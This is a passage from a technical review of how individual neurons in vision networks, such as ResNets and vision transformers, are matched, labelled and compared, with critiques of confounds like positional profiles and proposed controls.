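The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because α is below 1, larger models have more matches but a smaller proportion of matched neurons. For example, with an exponent of 0.6, a 15-fold increase from 40,000 to 600,000 neurons multiplies the number of matches by about 5.1 (15^0.6), so the share of neurons with a match falls to about a third of the original share. An exponent of 0.5 would leave about a quarter of the original share, and 0.7 about 44%.

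The fits are close, with R² values of around 0.99, but the vision curves have few points, with three pairs of models for DINOv2 and five each for Pixio and OpenCLIP. A power law has two adjustable parameters, so fitting three points well is not very hard. On the two longer curves, the three smallest pairs use Pixel Mean Flow generators, the fourth uses Sana, and the fifth uses Flux. Model size therefore changes together with the generator's design and the images it produces.

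Other results make a coincidence less likely. The exponents for language models were in the same range, with up to six pairs on a curve. Allowing more than one nearest neighbour increased the number of matches but hardly changed the exponents in the two series the researchers tested. The matches were spread over many layers, with no consistent pattern of depth across model sizes.

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, did not follow the trend, as its number of matches did not rise steadily with size. Dravid and colleagues suggest that this is because a change in training pushes DINOv3's intermediate representations to keep statistics from earlier in training. They did not test this by training a version without the constraint. Adding neurons is therefore not enough to produce the scaling pattern, even among transformers.

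A comparison between a ResNet and a vision transformer should control for size. If the pattern extends to convolutional networks, two large networks will have a lower share of matched neurons than two small ones of the same designs. Researchers who compared the share for two small ResNets with the share for a much larger ResNet and transformer could mistake the effect of size for a difference between architectures.

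### How many images, and which ones

Dravid and colleagues varied the number of images from 1 to 50,000 for one pair of Base-size models, a diffusion transformer and OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16. By 50,000, the number of matches had levelled off, and the set of matched neurons was almost the same as at the previous number of images tested. This stability does not rule out a systematic error. If every image has its main object in the middle, adding more such images also makes any match caused by that arrangement more stable.

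The researchers also tested whether generated images gave different results from real ones. A diffusion model's activations are available only while it generates an image, so they matched two recognition models instead, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 ViT-B/14. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, generated images produced about 93% as many matches as real ones. Of all the matches found with either kind of image, about 80% were found with both.

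Together, these two figures show how many individual matches changed. If real images gave 100 matches and generated images gave 93, an overlap of 0.8 would mean that about 86 matches were in both sets, 14 appeared only with real images and 7 appeared only with generated ones.

This was a fairly mild change of images. The experiment did not test narrow collections, such as microscope slides, drawings or pictures of a single species, which could give quite different matches.

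### Why the share of matched neurons might fall

Dravid and colleagues explain the scaling pattern with a model of how networks divide their neurons among features. They assume that there are more features than neurons, and that a few features are very useful for the task while most are only slightly useful. A feature's importance is proportional to r^(−β), where r is its rank and β is greater than 1.

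Each feature also has an isolation score s_r. This is the ratio, in the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly, between the variance that comes from the feature and the variance that comes from everything else. The network chooses the scores that maximise

Σ importance_r × log(1 + s_r)

while keeping their sum below a limit proportional to the number of neurons, N. The logarithm means that making a badly mixed feature cleaner helps more than further purifying a clean one. The best solution is

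s_r = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. The cutoff grows in proportion to N^(1/β), and so does the number of features isolated enough to match. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.67.

If two networks isolate a feature with the same isolation score s, and the other features mixed into their neurons are unrelated, the correlation between those neurons is s / (1 + s). A score of 1 gives a correlation of 0.5, and a score of 9 gives 0.9. A feature at the cutoff has a score of 0, but if the network grows to 15 times as many neurons, that feature's score rises to about 14, for a correlation of 0.93. A growing number of less important features remain mixed together in neurons that have no match in the other network.

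The model coherently explains the falling share, but the exponents alone are weak evidence for it. Nobody measured β separately, so almost any exponent below 1 would fit. The researchers also recovered the predicted exponents in simulations, but they built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons, so the simulations test the derivation and the matching method, not whether real networks divide their neurons this way. The model also assumes that both networks rank features in roughly the same order of importance, which is less certain for a ResNet and a transformer than for two transformers.

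### Whether matched neurons have one meaning

The capacity model also predicts that as networks grow, matched neurons should become cleaner and unmatched ones more mixed. Dravid and colleagues tested this using GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, as a judge.

For each neuron, the researchers averaged its activation over the patches of each image and selected the 20 images with the highest averages. They gave GPT-5.4 these images with the neuron's activation maps and used it to judge whether a single visual feature explained all 20 images. At each model size, they tested five groups of 100 matched neurons and five groups of 100 unmatched ones.

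In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, the share of neurons judged to have one meaning rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. The judge found fewer neurons with one meaning as the number of images it received increased from 2 to 50, but the gap between matched and unmatched neurons stayed about the same.

GPT-5.4, the judge, was tested with a prediction task on random neurons from OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. After studying a neuron's top 20 images, it received ten new ones without activation maps. Five were the neuron's next most activating images, and five were drawn at random from the less activating half of the set. GPT-5.4 sorted them with 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. About 87% of the images it selected were strongly activating, but it missed about 30% of the strongly activating images.

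This shows that the judge can often identify what a neuron responds to, but it is less clear whether the judge can tell if a neuron has one meaning. If a neuron responded to dogs and to car wheels, a judge that detected both could sort the ten new images perfectly and still misclassify the neuron. The new images also came from opposite ends of the neuron's activation range, which makes them easier to separate than images with moderate activations.

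Whether a neuron is judged to have one meaning also depends on how broad a meaning may be. Dravid and colleagues note that a neuron active for cats and dogs has one meaning if "mammal" counts as a feature and two if it does not. Their instructions to GPT-5.4 were permissive and allowed even a texture or a pattern with no obvious name to count. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the opposite trends in matched and unmatched neurons are harder to explain by permissive instructions, since the same instructions were used for both groups.

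### When two neurons share only a position

The shuffled baseline mixes up both images and positions, so it cannot distinguish neurons that respond to the same thing in an image from neurons that merely tend to be active in the same part of every image. The following argument is based on arithmetic, and *Rosetta Neurons* does not report a test of it.

Averaging a neuron's maps over all images gives its position profile. A neuron with a centre bias, for example, has a profile that is high in the middle and low at the edges. Each activation is the sum of this profile and a remainder that varies from image to image. At every position the remainder averages to zero over the images, so it is uncorrelated with any fixed profile. If f_u and f_v are the shares of two neurons' variance that come from their profiles, their correlation is

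r = r_profile × √(f_u f_v) + r_remainder × √((1 − f_u)(1 − f_v))

where r_profile is the correlation between the two profiles and r_remainder is the correlation between the remainders. Suppose both neurons have the same centre bias, it supplies 30% of each neuron's variance, and their remainders are unrelated. Then r = 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3. The neurons share no image feature, yet with thousands of images their correlation is far above anything that chance would produce.

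Shuffling the images while keeping every value at its original position would expose the problem. A map from one photograph would then be compared with a map from another, which breaks any link through image content but leaves the profiles aligned:

| Test | Neurons that share only the profile | Neurons that respond identically |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Images and positions shuffled together | 0 | 0 |
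| Images shuffled, positions kept | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Original images, each neuron's profile subtracted | 0 | 1.0 |

Shuffling everything removes all the correlation from both pairs, so both look genuine. Shuffling while keeping positions fixed shows that the neurons in the first pair share only their positional profile. Subtracting the profiles gives a score for each pair directly. The original score is still worth reporting because a neuron's profile can be a real consequence of what it detects. For example, a neuron that responds to sky will usually be active near the top of an image.

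Comparing with untrained networks does not solve this problem. A standard vision transformer has to learn where its patches lie in two dimensions, so neurons in two networks can acquire the same profile during training without sharing a visual feature. The untrained versions would not match, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that training had given the two neurons a shared visual feature.

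#### Evidence that networks carry position information

Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, measured how much position information remains in the output of vision transformers. They trained a linear model to predict a patch's horizontal and vertical position from its output vector, using a small sample of patches, and tested it on the other patches of the same image. The images were 100 microscope pictures of materials, chosen because they have no natural top, bottom or centre. A score of 1 means perfect prediction:

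| Model | Training | Position score (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO, Base | Without labels | 0.71 |
| DINOv2, Base | Without labels | 0.76 |
| MAE, Base | Filling in hidden patches | 0.79 |
| DINOv3, Small+ | Without labels | 0.97 |
| CLIP, Base | Images with captions | 0.12 |
| ViT, Base | ImageNet labels | 0.07 |

Some output coordinates in the DINO models varied smoothly across the image or outwards from its centre, almost regardless of what the image contained. Removing the four most position-dependent coordinates from the Small version of DINOv2 lowered its score only from 0.86 to 0.84, so the other coordinates also contained the information. *Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024) likewise separates a transformer's output into one part that depends on the image, one that depends only on position, and one that depends on both.

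These measurements were made on output vectors, not hidden feed-forward neurons. A high score also shows only that position can be recovered from many coordinates together, not how much of any one neuron's variance comes from position, so the 30% in the example is an assumption.

The results still make the problem plausible for *Rosetta Neurons*, whose two transformers were DINO and MAE. But they suggest that it doesn't fully explain the scaling study's results, because OpenCLIP followed the same trend as DINOv2, and CLIP had a low position score. DINOv3 had a very high score, so position information may have contributed to its unusual result, but its training also differs from DINOv2's in other ways.

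Convolutional networks can carry position information too, even though they apply the same filter everywhere. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, found a surprising amount of it in commonly used networks. One source is the border of zeros that many networks add around their maps, which gives filters near the edge a different input. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compared several kinds of border and found that zeros added the most position information. ResNet-50 normally uses zeros, so a ResNet channel and a transformer neuron could both respond more strongly in the centre than at the edges, or the reverse. Outlier tokens could add to this pattern, since they are more common near the borders.

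The photographs alone could also make unrelated neurons appear to match. People tend to put the subject of a picture near the middle, so a neuron for dogs and a neuron for teapots will both have average maps that peak there, even if neither network stores any information about position.

### Dictionaries for a single kind of object

This reasoning applies more strongly to the single-category dictionaries in *Rosetta Neurons*. With 1,600 images and many positions in each, accidental correlations should be small. The greater risk is that images within a category resemble one another.

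If most of the generated briards face the camera, their eyes, noses and mouths will appear in similar places across images. The fixed profile could then account for much more of a neuron's variance than it would across all of ImageNet. If two neurons had the same profile and it accounted for 70% of the variance in each, their correlation would be 0.7 even if the rest of their variance were unrelated. Shuffling the briard images among themselves, while keeping positions the same, would show how much of each match comes from this shared layout.

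Subtracting the profile would not separate features that always appear in the same places within a category, as a tongue and a mouth may. In a set of only dog images, a neuron for dogs and a neuron for all animals are active at the same positions, so their correlation is 1. If 10% of the images showed dogs and another 30% showed other animals, with each animal filling half of its image, the correlation would fall to 0.46.

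A dictionary for briards can therefore show that several networks have neurons that respond to a briard's nose, but not whether those neurons respond to noses in general, to dark round shapes, or to the middle of a face. *Rosetta Neurons* successfully transferred poses from dogs to cats, which suggests that some matches extend beyond the category in which they were found, but it did not test every match this way.

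### Controls for a ResNet and a vision transformer

The arguments above suggest which controls a direct comparison of ResNet channels and vision transformer neurons would need:

| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffle all positions in one network, in the same order for every neuron | The search finds matches because it makes so many comparisons |
| Shuffle the images but keep the positions | The neurons share a position profile |
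| Match untrained versions of both networks | The architectures and images produce matches without learning |
| Match ResNet channels with random mixtures of transformer neurons | The networks share features, but no single neuron carries them |
| Choose partners on half of the images and score them on the other half | The best score was partly luck |
| Repeat the search on varied photographs, including some with objects away from the centre | Different features happen to coincide in the original images |
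| Match the ResNet with a second ResNet of the same size | Any two training runs would differ this much |

The position-preserving shuffle should come first, because it tests an explanation that the existing controls don't rule out and requires no new training. For each neuron, the researcher would compare its best correlation in the original data with its best correlation after each shuffle, searching all possible partners again each time.

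Computing time is not a serious obstacle for models of this size. Dravid and colleagues needed about half an hour on eight A100 processors to match two models of roughly 100 million parameters each. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are both smaller, so even twenty repetitions of the search should take less than half a day on the same equipment.

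## Comparing neurons by the images that excite them

Even a correlation that passes all these controls doesn't show what feature two neurons share. To find out, researchers look at the images that activate each neuron most strongly, which they either find in a dataset or synthesise. If a ResNet channel and a transformer neuron both respond most strongly to dogs, they may be counterparts. This comparison doesn't need a common grid, and it works even if the researchers ran the two networks on different images. However, a neuron's strongest responses are only a tiny part of its behaviour.

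### Activation maximisation

Dataset images often leave it unclear which feature excites a neuron, because features rarely appear alone. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a neuron that responds to feathers. The images that excite it most would probably show birds, so a person couldn't tell whether it responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky.

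Activation maximisation tries to avoid this by building an image from scratch. It starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the neuron's activation, while the network's weights stay fixed:

x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, a(x) is the neuron's activation and η is the size of the step. Since a neuron has one value at each position, a(x) has to combine them. For a channel with an activation map A of H × W positions, Zimmermann and colleagues use the average:

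a(x) = (1/HW) Σ_{p,q} A[p, q]

For a transformer neuron with the value m_p at patch p, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, use the sum over patches:

a(x) = Σ_p m_p

On a fixed grid, the sum of a neuron's activations is their average multiplied by the number of positions, so the same image maximises both. Both are also higher when the neuron activates across the whole image, so the image that maximises them for a neuron that detects dogs' heads may be tiled with heads.

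Plain gradient ascent tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the neuron strongly but looks meaningless to a person. One remedy is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for unnatural images. Ghiasi and colleagues penalised total variation, TV, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. The other is augmentation, which alters the image at random before each step so that only robust patterns survive. With T_k standing for the k-th random alteration, the full objective is to maximise

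Σ_k [a(T_k(x)) − λ TV(T_k(x))]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper prints a plus sign before λ, which would reward noise, but its text describes the term as a penalty.

Ghiasi and colleagues took 400 steps, each using a batch of eight altered copies of the image. They shifted the image by up to 32 pixels, changed its colours and added random noise, which they reduced to zero by the end. A pattern that depends on exact pixel values no longer activates the neuron when the image shifts, but a curve or an area of fur still does. *Transformer and Mixer Features* combines shifts with a slight blur at each step.

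### Which transformer units gave readable images

Ghiasi and colleagues first tried activation maximisation on the attention step of ViT-B/16. Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The query and key determine how much weight one token gives another, and the value holds the content to pass on. Images optimised for single coordinates of these vectors were mostly high-frequency patterns and looked much the same in early and deep layers. Images optimised for feed-forward neurons, taken after GELU, were recognisable to people and progressed from edges and textures in early blocks to objects in later ones, as in convolutional networks.

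The researchers attributed the difference to width. Queries, keys and values each have only 768 coordinates, so features have to share them, whereas the 3,072 feed-forward neurons leave more room to keep features apart. The feed-forward layer's nonlinearity explains the difference at least as well. As with the residual stream, the queries and keys within an attention head could be rotated together without changing the attention weights, so their individual coordinates needn't represent anything in particular. The experiment changed both width and nonlinearity, so it can't separate their effects. Testing a transformer with only 768 hidden neurons in each feed-forward layer could separate them. If its neurons still gave readable images, width would not be the main reason.

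Zimmermann and colleagues objected to a step in the method that adds large-scale noise. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible again. They argued that the method was effectively searching image space at random, and they left synthetic images for transformer neurons out of their own study. If transformers and ResNets need different methods for generating images, differences between their images may come from the methods rather than the neurons.

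#### Activation patterns that resemble saliency maps

Ghiasi and colleagues also paired each synthetic image with the ImageNet photographs that most activated the same neuron, and plotted the neuron's value at every patch. The synthetic image for one neuron in layer 5 looked like gravel. That neuron's top photograph showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the neuron was active on almost all the rocky patches but not on the lizard. The researchers compared such patterns to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's output. These patterns support Raghu and colleagues' finding that patch tokens retain location, and extend it from whole tokens to individual neurons.

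In the last block, by contrast, a neuron that responded to shopping carts was active almost uniformly across the image. To test whether every token had received the same information, the researchers applied the classifier trained on the class token to single patch tokens, without further training. It classified 75.75% of ImageNet's validation images correctly on average across patches and 80.16% at the best patch, compared with 84.20% for the class token. Raghu and colleagues had found that patch tokens classified images poorly in a model with a class token, but their models were trained differently.

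High accuracy at every patch shows that category information has spread to all of them, but local information may remain. Still, a researcher correlating activation maps should report the last block separately, since a nearly uniform map can't be used to locate a feature.

### Backgrounds and fine detail

Many of the synthetic images for transformer neurons had detailed backgrounds. One neuron in layer 6 responded to grass and snow, and in a photograph of a wolf it was active only on the surroundings. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore tested how much the two architectures depend on backgrounds. They used the bounding boxes that come with some ImageNet photographs to hide either the object or everything around it. Their normalised top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five best guesses:

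| Network | Full image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 95.6% | 31.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.6% | 96.2% | 33.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 89.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 19.7% |

Hiding the background lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points and ResNet-50's by 8.3. The transformer was also considerably more accurate when only the background was visible. Ghiasi and colleagues point out that part of its advantage with objects may come from the shape of the boxes, because a rectangle around a wolf includes some of the snow at its feet. The photographs also came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks may have partly memorised them, and the networks came from different public collections and had been trained differently.

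In a second test, the researchers removed high-frequency detail such as fine texture from the test images. According to their curves, accuracy fell much more for ResNets than for vision transformers.

Both tests measure the outputs of whole networks, so they are weak evidence about which neurons each network contains. A ResNet could have a neuron that responds to snow but give it little weight when classifying. Still, the results suggest where to look for differences, for example among ResNet channels that respond to fine texture.

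Training can matter as much as architecture. In vision transformers trained on images with captions, Ghiasi and colleagues found neurons for broad concepts. One responded to skulls, zombies and bloody weapons, and another to disco balls, loudspeakers and a performer. They didn't find such neurons in transformers trained only to classify images. This comparison involved only transformers, but it means that a caption-trained transformer and an ImageNet-trained ResNet could have different neurons because of the captions rather than their architectures.

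### One procedure for both architectures

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied the same procedure to ViT-B/16 and the convolutional networks MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2. They changed the image's Fourier coefficients, which describe it as a sum of waves of different frequencies, rather than changing its pixels directly. They took 1,000 steps, with random alterations such as shifts and rotations.

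They credit the Fourier step with suppressing high-frequency noise, but as printed, the step can't do this alone. Apart from an overall scale, a Fourier transform just rotates the coordinates, and plain gradient ascent follows the same path in the rotated coordinates. Any reduction in noise would have to come from the random alterations or from an extra step that shrinks the high-frequency coefficients.

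The researchers first synthesised images for output neurons, which represent the categories. The images from all four networks showed red and black spots for a ladybird, orange and black wings for a monarch butterfly, and yellow-green clusters for a pineapple. ResNet50V2's shapes had sharp boundaries, while ViT-B/16's were more diffuse. For intermediate layers, the researchers reported that images progressed from textures to more complex structures in both architectures, but that the transformer's images became global earlier and were harder to interpret.

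The output images are good evidence that both architectures learned the categories' typical colours and patterns. This is unsurprising, since both had to classify them. The intermediate images are weaker evidence about neurons, because Zhu and Cangelosi optimised coordinates of the transformer's residual stream instead of its feed-forward neurons. The transformer's less readable images may therefore reflect the choice of unit. The researchers also judged the images by eye, and noted that ViT-B/16 (about 86 million parameters) was much larger than the other networks (4 to 26 million).

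### Automatic labels

Looking at images one neuron at a time is too slow for tens of thousands of neurons, so researchers have developed methods that label them automatically. Each method gives a neuron the label with the highest score, but the methods calculate the score differently.

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses photographs in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. As Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, describe it, the method enlarges a neuron's activation map and keeps only the strongest 0.5% of its values across all the images. It then divides the number of pixels where the neuron's mask M and the concept's mask L overlap by the number that either covers:

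IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

A score above 0.04 counts as a detection, which is easy to reach for small concepts but can be impossible for large ones. If a concept and the neuron's mask each cover 0.5% of all pixels, the neuron qualifies when only 8% of its mask lies on the concept. If the concept covers 20% of the pixels, the same neuron scores only 0.025 even when its entire mask lies on the concept. A researcher could apply the method to a transformer neuron by arranging its patch values in a grid, but every weakness of that map would also affect the label.

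Oikarinen and Weng's own method, CLIP-Dissect, needs no marked pixels. It averages a neuron's map to one number per image and uses CLIP to estimate how well each of 20,000 common words describes each image. The score for a word t is

score(t) = Σ_i log(1 + w_i (p(t | x_i) − 1)) − log p(t)

where p(t | x_i) is CLIP's probability for the word given image i. The weight w_i falls from 0.998 for the neuron's top image to 0.97 for its hundredth, and is zero for all the others, which then contribute nothing. The last term lowers the score of words that fit many neurons in the layer.

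CLIP-Dissect can label neurons in any architecture because it uses one number per image. Oikarinen and Weng demonstrated it on ViT-B/16, where the clearest labels were for places such as kitchens and highways, even though the network had been trained to classify objects. These labels described the encoder's output, not feed-forward neurons. They also had people rate the labels for 500 random neurons from two ResNets. On average, 65.5% of the labels were a good match, but they did not report the same test for the transformer. The method can also mislabel a neuron by naming something that accompanies the feature it detects. In ResNet-152, it gave the label "zebra" to a neuron that probably detects stripes, and it missed one that responds to white backgrounds. Srinivas and colleagues' *SAND* addresses this by masking the parts of each image where the neuron is inactive before using CLIP.

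*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a short phrase instead of choosing a word. It takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most and marks the regions where its activation is above the 99th percentile. If E is this set of regions, the score of a description d is

score(d) = log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The first term is the estimated probability that a person would describe the regions as d. The second penalises phrases that people would use for almost any neuron. To estimate both, the researchers had three people describe each of about 20,000 neurons, including 1,200 feed-forward neurons from a DINO vision transformer, 100 from each block.

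To test MILAN across architectures, the researchers trained it on convolutional networks and compared its descriptions of transformer neurons with people's descriptions. The similarity was 0.34 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of texts. Training on ResNet-152 and testing on AlexNet gave 0.35, and the reverse gave 0.28. Changing to a transformer therefore made the task no harder than changing between convolutional networks. This suggests that people use similar terms to describe the images that most excite neurons in both architectures, but the test didn't compare particular neurons.

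People often described the same neuron differently. Average agreement between people was only 0.23 for DINO and 0.21 for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-152. For one neuron in AlexNet, one person mentioned whiskers and flowers, another rows of thin lines, and a third lines radiating from a centre. Two neurons with different labels can therefore still respond to the same thing.

The labels do support a broad claim about layers. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labelled neurons throughout vision transformers and found mostly colours and patterns in early layers and objects in late ones, the same order that Ghiasi and colleagues saw in synthetic images. Matching individual neurons by label is much harder. If 5% of the neurons in both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 had the label "dog", 755 ResNet channels and 1,843 ViT neurons would share it, giving about 1.4 million possible pairs. Common labels will also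 coincide by chance, so shared labels need a null baseline.

### How well people can predict a neuron

Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well people understand a neuron after studying its top images. They showed participants nine photographs that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least. The participants then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The study covered 767 units in nine models, and about 76,000 responses passed its quality checks.

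Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. ViT-B and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the study, but most differences between models were not statistically significant. The transformer units came from feed-forward layers, while the ResNet units included outputs of convolution and normalisation layers, many of them taken before the nonlinearity.

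Participants did worse when the researchers replaced the photographs with synthetic images for the convolutional networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested people with synthetic images for both convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Participants looked at two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered, and judged which would activate the neuron more. The task was significantly harder with the transformer's neurons than with those of ResNet50 and VGG16, which did not differ significantly from each other. The transformer's neurons may be harder to understand, or the synthetic images may represent them less well.

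Human studies are too expensive to cover whole networks. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed replacing human experiments with simulated ones. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced an automatic score that correlates well with the human results. Its companion page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that the score also reproduces the human ranking of models. Such scores measure how predictable each neuron is, so a ResNet and a transformer could score equally well even if their neurons respond to different features.

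### Two neurons labelled "dog"

Suppose a ResNet neuron and a transformer neuron both have an average activation of 10 for close-ups of dogs, which make up 1% of a set of 50,000 images. The ResNet neuron also has an activation of 5 for another 20% of the images, which show other furry things. The transformer neuron has an activation of 5 for a different 20%, which show lawns. Both are inactive for all other images. The 500 strongest responses of both neurons are to dogs, so a method that uses the top 100 images would label both "dog".

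Each neuron has a mean of 0.01 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.1 and a variance of 0.01 × 100 + 0.2 × 25 − 1.1² = 4.79. The average of their product is 1, so their covariance is 1 − 1.21 = −0.21. Their correlation is −0.04, even though their top images are the same.

Comparing top images can also miss a good match. If two neurons' responses to 50,000 images follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9, the neurons will share only about eight of their top 20 images. A researcher who compared the two sets directly might conclude that the neurons differ.

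The first problem occurs in real networks. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from different parts of the response range of ResNet neurons with especially clear labels. The labels fitted the top 0.1% of images quite well, but many images in the top 1% and top 5% showed other concepts, only loosely related to the label. Labels for colours fitted these wider ranges better. MILAN's labels can even miss part of what the top images show. Its label for a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

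Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar problem with people. They repeated their experiment on ResNet-50 and a caption-trained ResNet-50, taking the new photographs from less extreme parts of the response range, starting at the 99th percentile. Even this small change reduced accuracy sharply, and with synthetic images accuracy fell almost to chance. The neurons people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder version. They did not repeat this test with transformers.

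A better test would sample a neuron's whole response range. A researcher could rank all the images by the neuron's average activation and draw equal numbers from several bands, such as the top 0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, and the bottom 75%. The score should weight each band's result by the band's share of all images, or rare strong responses would dominate it again.

The description also has to predict responses to images that weren't used to write it. To compare two architectures, a person or a model would use the ResNet neuron's description to predict the transformer neuron's activation on each new image. The researcher would then correlate these predictions with the real activations. Predictions from the transformer neuron's own description would be the baseline. If both descriptions predicted the activations equally badly, they would be too poor to show whether the neurons match. The GPT-5.4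 judge in Dravid and colleagues' study also made predictions on new images, but those images came from opposite ends of the activation range.

Since both networks can process the same photographs, the researcher can also select those that strongly activate one neuron but leave the other nearly inactive. In the example, these would be the photographs of furry things and lawns, which the label "dog" does not predict.

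## Single neurons against combinations of neurons

All of these comparisons pair one neuron with one other neuron. When a ResNet channel has no counterpart in a vision transformer, the transformer may lack the channel's feature, or several of its neurons may represent the feature together. Telling these cases apart requires analyzing combinations of neurons.

### The same features on rotated axes

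Suppose fur and wheels are uncorrelated across a set of images, and the amounts of each, f₁ and f₂, have the same variance. A ResNet has one neuron for fur, a₁ = f₁, and one for wheels, a₂ = f₂. A transformer has two neurons that mix them:

b₁ = (f₁ + f₂) / √2

b₂ = (f₂ − f₁) / √2

These are the ResNet's two axes rotated by 45 degrees. The transformer has lost no information, since (b₁ − b₂)/√2 equals f₁ and (b₁ + b₂)/√2 equals f₂. But the fur neuron a₁ has a correlation of only 1/√2, or about 0.71, with b₁, and −0.71 with b₂. A search that compares single neurons would find only a mediocre match for a feature that both networks represent perfectly.

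The score falls further as a neuron combines more features. A neuron that combines n such features equally has a correlation of 1/√n with each of them, which is 0.5 for four features and 0.25 for sixteen. If 3,072 neurons carried 3,072 uncorrelated features on randomly rotated axes, the neuron most correlated with a given feature would typically have a correlation of only about 0.06.

Two trained networks will not be exact rotations of each other, because ReLU and GELU remove most negative values. In the example, b₂ is negative whenever there is more fur than wheels, so a transformer with ReLU would need a third neuron to represent that half of the range. The transformer could still hold all the information about fur without a fur neuron.

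A direct check is to predict the ResNet channel from a weighted sum of transformer neurons, as Li and colleagues did between copies of AlexNet. The prediction has to be scored on new images. A regression with 3,072 neurons and 10,000 independent measurements would explain about 31% of a channel's variance even if the neurons were pure noise, because it has so many weights to adjust. Comparing sums of different sizes then helps to explain a missing match:

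| Best single neuron | Sum of a few neurons | Sum of all neurons | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | The channel has a counterpart |
| Poor | Good | Good | A few neurons share the feature |
| Poor | Poor | Good | The feature is spread widely, or related features allow a guess |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The feature is absent, or a weighted sum cannot extract it |

The third row is hard to interpret. If cows in the photographs usually stand on grass, a sum of the transformer's neurons for grass, brown and legs may predict a ResNet's cow channel quite well, even if the transformer never represents cows. A regression on all neurons is therefore a more lenient test of whether two networks share a feature than a search for single neurons.

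### Soft matching and the rotation test

Searching for single neurons would have little point if networks' axes were arbitrary. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) tested whether the axes of different networks line up better than arbitrary axes would. The test required a score that, unlike CKA, changes when the axes rotate and that works for layers with different numbers of neurons.

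A one-to-one rule cannot pair all the neurons of two layers of different sizes, so soft matching lets neurons divide themselves among several partners. If one layer has N_x neurons and the other N_y, the score is

s(X, Y) = max over P of Σ P_ij r(x_i, y_j)

where r is the Pearson correlation and P_ij is the share of the matching that goes to neurons i and j. No share can be negative. The shares of each neuron in the first layer must add up to 1/N_x, and those of each neuron in the second to 1/N_y. The problem is the same as shipping goods from N_x warehouses to N_y shops as profitably as possible, when every warehouse has to empty its stock and every shop has to fill its shelves. For layers of equal size, the score is simply the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching.

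Khosla and Williams compared soft matching with a many-to-one rule that averages each neuron's best correlation. In their example, networks X and Y have three neurons each, with nothing in common, and network Z contains copies of all six. The many-to-one rule gives X and Y perfect scores with Z, but a score of zero with each other. Soft matching gives X and Y a score of 0.5 with Z, because each matches only half of Z's neurons.

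That penalty matters when comparing a ResNet with a transformer. If all 1,024 channels in ResNet-50's third stage had perfect counterparts among the 3,072 neurons of a ViT-B/16 feed-forward layer, and the other 2,048 neurons were unrelated to the ResNet, the soft matching score would be only 1/3. The average best match would be 1 for the ResNet's channels and about 1/3 for the transformer's neurons. Reporting both averages would show that the low score came from the transformer's extra neurons.

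The rotation test uses the soft matching score as follows:

1. Record two networks' activations on the same images and compute their score.
2. Draw a random rotation Q of the first network's axes.
3. Apply Q in small steps, using Qᵅ with α rising from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation).
4. Compute the score again at each step.

Rotation should lower the score if the two networks' axes line up, and make no systematic difference if the axes are unrelated. For example, if two networks each have one neuron for fur and one for wheels, a rotation of 45 degrees lowers their score from 1 to 0.71, while CKA stays at 1.

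Khosla and Williams ran the test on convolutional networks trained to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 collections. The score fell steadily with rotation when they compared two copies of ResNet20 trained from different starting weights, ResNet20 with VGG16, and networks trained on different collections, in both early and late layers. The result is good evidence that single neurons are meaningful units of comparison in convolutional networks, even when the designs differ. It is not direct evidence about transformers, since ResNet20 and VGG16 are both convolutional. Because the score is an average over a layer, a minority of well-aligned neurons could produce much of the fall.

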